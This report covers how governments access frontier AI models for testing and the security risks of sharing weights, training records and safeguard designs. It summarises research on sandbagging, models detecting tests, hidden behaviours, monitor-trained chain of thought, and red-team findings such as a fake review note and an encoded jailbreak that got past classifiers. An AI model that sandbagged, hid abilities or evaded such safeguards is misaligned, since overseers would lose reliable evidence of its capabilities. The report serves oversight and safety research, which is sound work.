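# Protecting frontier AI model weights and company secrets shared with government overseers

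## What government overseers ask to see

A frontier AI model is at least as capable as any other in existence when its developer builds it. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, make the leading models and keep most of the details secret. Government bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union now examine these models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, sometimes before the public can use them. Much of that work only requires putting questions to a model and recording the answers, but some requires the file that makes up the model, the records of how the company trained it, or the design of the filters that stop it from helping bioterrorists. These are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a government that collects them gives criminals and foreign intelligence services another place to steal them from.

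### Weights, and why a copy is worth so much

A frontier AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, using an enormous body of text, code and images, until the model produces useful output. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer by layer, to produce the next piece of the answer. RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes weights as the learnable parameters that "encode the core capabilities of an AI model". Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its maker, and can also alter it.

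The file is small for something so expensive. Take a model with one trillion parameters and suppose that each occupies two bytes, a common format:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes

That fits on a few ordinary home-computer drives. Developers can shrink the file further by storing each number less precisely. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released publicly in August 2025, has 116.8 billion parameters, and that it stores most of them at 4.25 bits each, a little over half a byte. The file is about 65 gigabytes, compared with about 234 at two bytes per parameter. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would take up roughly half a terabyte.

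The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A copy of the model's weights costs the price of the drives and works exactly as well as the original. RAND calls weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they contain the results of its spending on data, algorithms and computing power.

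A thief would still be slightly worse off than the owner, because running a model of that size takes many specialised chips and the thief gets none of the later updates. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best models that anyone can download, so a stolen model would probably lose its advantage over freely available ones within about that time. Until then, the company cannot recall the stolen model, and the safeguards are unlikely to survive the theft. Some safeguards are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, and a little further training can undo those. Others are filters that run on the company's own servers, so they don't apply to a copy running elsewhere.

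### The rest of the list

Overseers may also want training details, meaning the data, code, methods and design choices used to make a model, including know-how that exists only in the heads of staff. Developers treat these details as a secret separate from the weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that most companies that publish a model's weights do not publish its training code or datasets, which suggests that they consider the training details valuable even after releasing the weights.

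The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is probably the broadest official statement of what an overseer may demand. It allows the Commission to request source code, weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. The Commission can request every level of access that the company's own employees have. Overseers also ask for the documents that explain how a company manages risk.

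- Weights allow an overseer to run a model freely, change it and look inside it. A leak would give a competitor the product without the cost of building it, give criminals a version whose refusals they can remove, and bring a rival state level with the frontier at a stroke.
- Training data and code show what went into a model and how. The harm from a leak falls mainly on trade and national advantage, because a competitor or a foreign laboratory could use the material to build its own next model sooner. That harm can outlast the loss of any single model.
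- Training-run records cover the settings, the computing power, the intermediate versions and the attempts that failed. A leak would spare a rival the expense of repeating the failures.
- Internal test results tell an overseer what the company already knows about dangerous abilities. In the wrong hands they would show which model is worth misusing and for what, and they could cost the company customers or investors.
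- Safeguard designs describe how a company blocks misuse. Anthropic, in a risk report on its own models, lists real-time classifiers (smaller programs that screen for harmful content), offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty programme among its protections against chemical and biological misuse. The main harm of a leak is to public safety, since anyone trying to get weapons advice out of the model would know what to evade.
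- Security plans set out where copies of the weights sit, who can reach them and how the company would notice an intruder. A leak does little damage by itself, but it makes every other theft on this list easier.

One reason an agency might want old training records, even when it can test the finished model, is the "chain of thought", the working that many models write out before they answer. Overseers would like to read it for signs of bad intent. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which developers trained a system using the scores of a monitor that read this working, and the working became a less reliable guide to what the system was doing. After such training, the text may look innocent. Training records would show whether the company had trained a model this way, which a conversation with the model probably would not reveal.

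### Who the overseers are

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. By November 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its agreements with developers from earlier that year use the old name. It works through voluntary agreements and, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, so a company that shares a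 model with CAISI may be sharing it with staff from several agencies.

CAISI is a small organisation for this job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and reports that the center has lost staff and has no permanent head. The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI also tests models by agreement with their developers, and the two bodies have worked together.

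The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence and cyber agency, is a newer overseer. Under an executive order of June 2026, its director decides which models have hacking abilities strong enough to call for early government access. A developer that hands the NSA a model for a safety test is dealing with an agency that also wants to use the model itself. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The article, citing The New York Times, describes the agency trying out a version of Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

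A second Commerce Department body, the Bureau of Industry and Security, also has an interest in models. It administers export controls, the rules on which goods, software and technical information may go abroad or to foreign nationals. It is concerned more with who can obtain a technology than with how a model behaves, but the two questions can overlap. In June 2026 a dispute over export controls took some of Anthropic's most advanced models offline for a time. The dispute was partly about how dangerous a flaw in the models was. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models could produce the same results, and that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. An agency would struggle to settle a disagreement like that without detailed evidence from inside the company.

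Unlike the voluntary testers, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, can require developers to provide information. If the answers are insufficient, or if its panel of scientists raises an alert about a serious risk, it can evaluate the model directly, and it can fine a company that refuses access, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can also appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. These experts must maintain secrecy and their own security measures, but each appointment adds people, and perhaps computers, that the company has to trust.

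### Use, viewing and custody

Officials tend to use the word "access" for arrangements with very different risks. Defense One notes that in the NSA's case it might mean using a model through a service that the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving access to test the security of classified networks. Three narrower words help to distinguish these arrangements.

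Use means sending inputs to a model that runs on someone else's machines and receiving its outputs. Viewing means reading material, such as code, training records or weights, on systems or premises that someone else controls, without taking a copy. Custody means holding a copy on the overseer's own systems.

An agency that only uses a model never has the weights, so nobody can steal them from the agency. A person who views a document can remember it, or photograph it if the room is badly run, but could not memorise two terabytes of numbers. An agency that holds a copy of the weights exposes the whole file to every weakness in its own security for as long as it keeps the copy. The company still has the original, so a thief can steal the weights from either place.

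Governments already have custody of some commercial models, for purposes other than oversight. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, runs OpenAI's o3 model for national security research on Venado, a supercomputer it moved to a classified network earlier in 2025. A computer on such a network cannot reach OpenAI's public service, so the weights have to be on the government's side. This shows that a developer will sometimes let a frontier model leave its own buildings for a suitable customer and facility.

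An overseer may prefer custody of a model to use of it for reasons beyond technical convenience. An agency that relies on use can lose access partway through its work, as parts of the NSA temporarily did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute, according to Defense One. The company can also watch what the agency does. Test questions about weapons or hacking may themselves be classified, and a developer that sees them could, deliberately or not, train its next model to pass. The European Commission's regulation allows it to require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's activity to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of an evaluation. However, switching off these logs weakens one of the ways a company detects theft.

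### A test that needs the dangerous material

Suppose an agency wants to find out whether a new model hides abilities or resists correction. It starts by using the model, asking it to break into a practice computer network, and the model fails. There are at least two possible explanations. The model may be unable to do the task, or it may be able to but didn't. The second explanation has become harder to dismiss. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

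Asking more questions has limited value, because the model may treat each one as another test. The agency would learn more by training the model briefly on a few successful break-ins. If performance then improves far more than so little training could explain, the model probably already had the ability. The agency could also examine the model's internal activity during the failed attempt for signs that it had detected a test. To study resistance to correction, the agency could train the model to drop some behaviour and then check whether the behaviour returns under conditions that suggest nobody is watching. The training records would help the agency interpret the results, since they show which behaviours the company had already tried to remove.

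All of this requires access to the model's internals or to records of how the company made it. The agency does not need custody of the model for every step, since the company could in principle run the extra training on its own machines under the agency's instructions. But the agency would then rely on the company to run the test honestly, and the company's honesty is part of what the agency wanted to check.

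Refusals can hide a model's abilities as effectively as deception can, so testers often ask for a reduced-safeguard model, in which the developer has weakened or removed the refusals and filters. NIST says that developers "frequently" give CAISI such models. This version tends to be the most informative, but also the most dangerous if stolen, because a thief would have few safeguards left to remove. An agency that tests the ordinary version through an ordinary interface avoids that danger but is more likely to clear a model whose abilities it never saw.

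## What each level of access reveals and exposes

What a tester finds depends heavily on how much access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made this argument in the form that later work builds on, using three terms borrowed from software security. A tester with black-box access sees only a model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, and white-box access lets the tester inspect and alter the internals. Each step up allows more kinds of test but also gives the tester more information that could leak.

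### Black-box access

Black-box access can include much more than a public chatbot. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also counts reduced-safeguard models, versions saved partway through training, the unedited chain of thought, and a switch that turns off the safety filters. With all of these, a tester can find dangerous knowledge, gaps in the filters and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and can usually tell whether the model is refusing a task or can't do it.

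*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. If an agency wants to know whether a product will give a novice usable instructions for a weapon, the most direct test is to prompt the product for them.

The weakness is coverage. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts just 20 tokens long is

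100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

However long a tester searches, the model may still be able to give a worse answer than the worst one found.

The weights stay with the developer, so the main thing that can leak is what the tester learned, such as a working jailbreak or dangerous answers from a model with reduced safeguards. Outputs also have some value to a competitor, who can train another model to imitate them (distillation). *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through automated queries.

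### Grey-box access

The most common grey-box signal is the log-probability. Before a model produces each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A grey-box tester sees the token the model produced, as a black-box tester does, and also how likely that token and the alternatives were.

This helps with rare failures. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can supply the answer and add up the figures for its tokens:

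log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + …

The tester can use the sum to get the probability of that answer without waiting for it to appear. The sum covers only that exact wording, so the tester still has to think of what to look for.

Charnock and colleagues also place fine-tuning on the tester's own data at this level. Fine-tuning is brief extra training, which a developer can offer as a service without revealing the weights. Casper and colleagues instead class it as a white-box technique. This difference in classification matters because the best evidence for deeper access comes from fine-tuning.

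Log-probabilities can also reveal a model's dimensions. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* numbers, its internal summary of the text so far, by a fixed table to get one score per token. The vocabulary might have 100,000 tokens while *h*, the hidden dimension, is only several thousand, so every list of 100,000 scores depends on just *h* numbers. A tester who collects more than *h* such lists can find *h* by calculating how many of them are independent of one another. (Using log-probabilities instead of raw scores adds at most one to the count.) Citing research by Nicholas Carlini and others, Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could work out a model's size and architecture this way. These details may be company secrets, but nobody can run a model knowing only its dimensions. Fine-tuning carries a different risk, since the tester ends up with a tested method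 for removing the safeguards.

### White-box access

White-box access adds the activations, which are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it runs, and the gradients, which show how a small change to any input or weight would affect the output. With gradients, a tester can calculate which change to a prompt is most likely to get the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, instead of guessing. With activations, the tester can look for information that the model represents internally but leaves out of its output.

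Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor testing whether a model shifts its answers to suit a user's politics can, with black-box access, only collect examples in which it did or didn't. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no probe can do this, the model probably isn't using that information. Outputs rarely provide such evidence that a fault is absent.

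White-box access that includes reading the weights exposes the whole model. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders recovered parts of a model from other internal signals, without reading the weights. They reported in January 2026 that no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the experiments on what such access adds use models that anyone can download.

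### How much deeper access changes the findings

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight methods of "unlearning" to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small public model from Meta. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions for each method and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that search for effective prompts and six that tamper with the activations or the weights.

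The test was a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 70%. The method that best removed the knowledge while keeping the model useful lowered the score to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so a black-box tester would reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, using no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points. AISI then contributed a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. One unlearning method held the score to 36%, but it left the models struggling to write fluently.

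These results come from one small model. Fine-tuning can overstate what an ordinary customer could get from a filtered service, but it is a fair measure of what a thief could get from stolen weights.

Che and colleagues knew which knowledge to look for, but a tester who suspects deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", doesn't know whether there is anything to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project of AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, used a contest to study whether testers could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password represented any cue a real model might use to infer that it wasn't being tested. The other models were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the search. A second team had to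 identify which models were sandbagging.

The second team had 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models. It classified one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagger and labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. Reading transcripts and varying the prompts failed because the first team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. Probes of the activations did better, but the odd habits caused false positives. The team then had another 80 hours with fine-tuning allowed. Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it also improved some honest models, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

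That result could be enough for an overseer, which mostly needs to know what a model can do. Fine-tuning revealed this even when it could not show whether the model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

The evidence for looking inside a model is much weaker than the evidence for retraining it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, was a black-box one that used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to complete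 as plain text. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on those trained hardest not to confess. One white-box tool, which pushed the activations towards "honesty", cut success to 22.3% because models admitted to faults they didn't have.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, was part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often got useful evidence from a tool but failed to draw the right conclusion. A more capable investigator might do better. But Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found the same ranking in a different setting. They trained models to use a secret fact while denying that they knew it. White-box methods helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but starting the model's reply with the first words of a confession worked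 better.

These winning methods are black-box only in that they don't need access to the model's internals. Forcing the opening of a reply or removing the chat format requires an interface that a developer may not offer to the public. An agency could gain a good deal by asking for such an interface, with little risk to the weights.

Testing a model's outputs works best for behaviour that the model displays or talks about. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a strong correlation (0.79) between how often models put a planted bias into words and how often a black-box audit identified it. Output testing is well suited to ordinary dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and visible habits. It is a poor guide to abilities that training has suppressed, deliberate underperformance and behaviour that changes under test, because in each case the outputs look the same as those of a model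 with no hidden ability or behaviour.

### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, by combining three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They match these levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information (each level adds to the last) | Time |
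|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including reduced-safeguard versions | Outline of training topics; system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model); summary statements about internal tests; how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including log-probabilities and fine-tuning | Settings used when the model runs; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
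| AL3 | White-box | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; exact filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and think companies could provide AL2 now. AL3 would suit a model whose release depends on the test results.

Information makes testing more efficient. A system prompt can show that a model failed a question because its developer told it to avoid the subject. Full internal reports can show that a company published only its better results. But this information can leak without anyone copying a large file, because evaluators who work for several companies carry some of it from one to the next.

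Giving evaluators more time mostly delays the company's release and takes some staff attention. Charnock and colleagues note that some outside evaluators have had under a week, which leaves little time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. But extra time or documents can't fully replace access to the model. For example, a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger) is very hard to find from outputs, even for a tester who has the entire training dataset.

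Testing a single model cannot answer questions about the company itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how far an audit can be trusted rather than how much access auditors have. At AAL-1, auditors spend weeks with black-box access and mostly rely on the company's word. AAL-2 takes months, and the auditors check that the model they tested is the one customers are using. AAL-3 involves white-box access over several years and an account of how the company uses its computers. It is the first level at which auditors would expect to detect a major training run that the company had not disclosed. AAL-4 is meant to catch deliberate deception, even by a well-resourced company. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

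### RUSI's map of the risks

The paper by Hurel and colleagues, published in May 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, sets types of access against types of security risk. It has seven risk categories:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
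- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by inserting a backdoor.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards without altering the model.
- Accidental exposure: sensitive material gets out through a mistake.
- Credential compromise: someone steals an evaluator's login.
- Access persistence: an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends, and someone uses it.

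Weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, appears separately as a possible outcome. The summary lists six types of access, but the printed matrix divides them into eight rows. These are the ratings for five of them, with a dash where the matrix gives none:

| Risk | Queries | Reading internals | Altering internals | Training data | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – | – |
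| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | – | High | – | – |

"High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. The ratings don't measure how bad the harm would be. Queries and altering internals both rate high for jailbreaks, for instance, but the developer can often fix a jailbreak found through queries, while a loss of weights is permanent.

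Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to alter a model's internals is the riskiest type of access overall, but that permission to read them carries a greater risk of theft. Much of the danger in altering a model depends on which copy the tester alters. If the developer sets up a separate copy for the test and deletes it afterwards, a backdoor in that copy would never reach customers. An overseer could therefore do the kind of fine-tuning that worked so well for Che and Taylor without the highest risk of theft.

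The matrix rests on the judgement of 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They limited the work to evaluation companies and independent researchers, leaving out regulators and law enforcement. Some of the risks are probably higher for a government agency, because it may hold material from several rival companies at once and foreign intelligence services would target its networks even without that material.

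### A copy of the weights, or only the operations

Casper and colleagues describe de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters. In their table of audit techniques, it permits every test that full white-box access does, from simple prompts to fine-tuning and the study of internals. On this view, an overseer never needs custody of the weights. The experiments described above support this view, since a developer's own computers could have run them all and returned the results.

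One objection is that letting an auditor operate on a model can also let the auditor copy it. Suppose an auditor can choose a list of numbers, have the system multiply it by one of the model's tables of weights, and see the result. If the list is all zeros except for a single 1, the result is a column of the table. Repeating this for each position copies the whole table. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that products of weights and activations may allow reconstruction, so someone has to screen requests. If the company does the screening, it can delay or refuse tests it doesn't want run. The researchers suggest a process for settling such disputes, and describe designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure interface as an open research problem.

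Another objection is that the agency has to trust the company, which could put a different model behind the interface or learn the tests by watching them. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. Taking custody of the weights would let the agency test unobserved, but it only partly prevents substitution, because a company willing to connect the wrong model could also deliver the wrong file. Either way, the agency would have to compare the model it tested with the one customers are using.

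Letting the agency run operations on a model without giving it a copy seems easier to justify when the company is cooperating and the agency wants to know what the model can do. A copy lets the agency choose its tests without asking, keep them secret and repeat them years later, but it doesn't allow any new kind of test. A copy is most useful when the agency suspects the company of deceiving it. Even then, the agency couldn't use a copy of one model to learn about another that the company had not disclosed.

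## What developers share with governments and what they hold back

So far, governments have examined frontier models mostly by using them. Developers have let official testers try unreleased models, supplied versions that don't refuse requests and explained how their safeguards work. No developer appears to have said publicly that it gave a testing body the weights. OpenAI did let the weights of o3 go to Los Alamos, but the laboratory wanted to use the model, and a developer is less likely to welcome an agency that is looking for faults.

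### The testing agreements

Nearly all of this sharing happens under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two American agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. NIST said at the time that the institute would suggest safety improvements to both companies and work closely with its British counterpart. The two companies later renegotiated their agreements to match CAISI's new instructions from the Trump administration, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026.

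The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after a model's release. NIST adds that they "support testing in classified environments", which could eventually lead companies to give an overseer their weights, for the same reason that o3's weights had to go to Los Alamos. NIST's announcement doesn't mention any case of this happening. It also omits the confidentiality terms, so outsiders can't tell what CAISI promised the companies in return for access.

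CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations suggests that early access has become fairly routine, but it doesn't show how deep that access was. The best public evidence of that is in the accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI published on the same day in September 2025.

### What the testers received in 2025

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with both bodies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists the materials the company shared for UK AISI's tests of its protections against biological misuse. Both companies supplied models with reduced safeguards, which they call "helpful-only" models.

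| Material | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, and helpful-only models | Helpful-only models |
| Unreleased safeguards | Early versions of its classifiers | Prototypes of its safeguard systems |
| Documents | Safeguard design, known weaknesses, internal reports, lists of prohibited requests | Internal policy on biological misuse, details of safeguard design |
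| Signals during tests | Classifier scores | Chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse |
| Protections switched off | Some or all, depending on the version | Selected safeguards, and the system that bans abusive accounts |
| Weights, training data, training-run records | Not listed | Not listed |

Testers working on Anthropic's classifiers found that a false note claiming a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the filter. They also built a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests, by encoding the exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards because patching only that jailbreak would have left similar ones working. AISI's work for OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

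CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later found two security flaws in it. CAISI at first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but it then combined them with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

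OpenAI says that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for an attacker to discover without AISI's inside information. This is a good argument for deep access, but it also suggests how useful the same information would be to an attacker who stole it.

These are the companies' own accounts, and companies tend to publicise collaborations that went well. However, the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the main point, that both companies gave the institute in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

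Almost everything in the table concerns safeguards. A developer benefits when experts attack its safeguards for free, because it can fix the flaws they find and replace a design that leaks. It gains much less from showing an agency how it trains its models, and it can't undo a leak of that knowledge to a rival. Neither company lists fine-tuning, although it was the best technique for recovering suppressed abilities in experiments by Che and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues. The testers of 2025 were therefore better equipped to find holes in a filter than hidden abilities in a model.

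### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 to make early government access to models more systematic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model", a label for models with sufficiently advanced hacking abilities. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together.

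The 30-day window was a compromise. According to the Washington lobbying firm BGR, Trump had been due to sign a draft on 21 May that allowed up to 90 days, but he rejected it hours before the signing. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Thirty calendar days give testers about 21 working days, just over the 20 that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum for their two lower levels of access. Fourteen would give them only ten.

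The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and on how officials may use and disclose what they receive. Insider risk is the danger that somebody with permission to see the material will steal or leak it. The list covers the main ways secrets could be exposed, but the order leaves the content of every requirement to the framework. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so if an official leaked a developer's secrets, the developer would have to rely on its own agreement with the agency or on another law.

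The order also does not define "access", so a developer could presumably comply by letting officials use a model through the company's own service, without transferring the weights.

A company can decline to hand over a model, but it cannot stop the government from labeling the model as covered. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests, and agencies share the results with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The label alone does not oblige a company to do anything, and the order rules out using the framework as a basis for mandatory licensing. Koopman's objection has more force if the government is willing to use other powers against a model that worries it,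 as it did ten days after the order was signed.

### The export-control order against Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The controls essentially banned foreign users from both, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic suspended the models for all users, including Americans. The government was worried about a jailbreak. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the episode "chaotic" and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

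The legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses a "deemed export" theory, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it. But a model's future answers don't exist yet, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access to something is not a release. The government could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

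The settlement matters more for oversight than the legal theory. ITPro reports that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to end the dispute. The administration then lifted the controls. Anthropic made the offer to get its products back on sale, within weeks of the executive order that had described early access as voluntary.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave the government their names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime without clear authority from Congress.

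The Center, a left-leaning think tank, also infers that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is a guess, since OpenAI's statement mentions only the request. But any developer thinking of refusing access after June 2026 had to consider that the government might restrict its next model. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main complaint is that no court or published rule constrains the next such action.

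### The unpublished framework

The administration completed the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that only participating companies will see the details, which should include the rules for the 30-day window and the protections the order promised. Defense One reports that the White House told major developers the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. In a joint letter, organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework to be released, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

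There is a reasonable case for classifying the hacking tests, since developers could otherwise train for them and the tasks might show foreign agencies which weaknesses the NSA knows about. The case for hiding the confidentiality rules is much weaker, because they set out the government's duties and the White House could publish most of them without revealing anything about a company or a particular building's defences. A developer outside the programme can't currently judge how safe its secrets would be inside it. The public may also be learning less about the results, since the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) refers to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings.

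It is also unclear how much the agencies receive. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, but CISA, which defends civilian government networks, did not. Two months later the executive order gave CISA a part in designing the tests. In August the NSA's deputy director said his agency wanted access to all the models, but he did not say whether any developer had yet provided an unreleased one.

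### Developers' reasons for holding back

Anthropic's main public explanation for withholding research details from governments is competition. It says those details could speed up other developers, and an official who learns them may later go to work for one.

Theft is a separate concern, because a company can trust an agency's staff and still doubt the security of its computers. The White House evidently accepts that the risk is real, since the order covers cybersecurity and insider risk.

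Lawyers and lobbyists have been more open than the developers about some of the other reasons. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised companies to examine the intellectual-property terms carefully before joining, since the details were still open to negotiation. It also raised the issue of liability. The order sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws. A court might later order the disclosure of that information, which could show people suing a developer which flaws it knew about and when.

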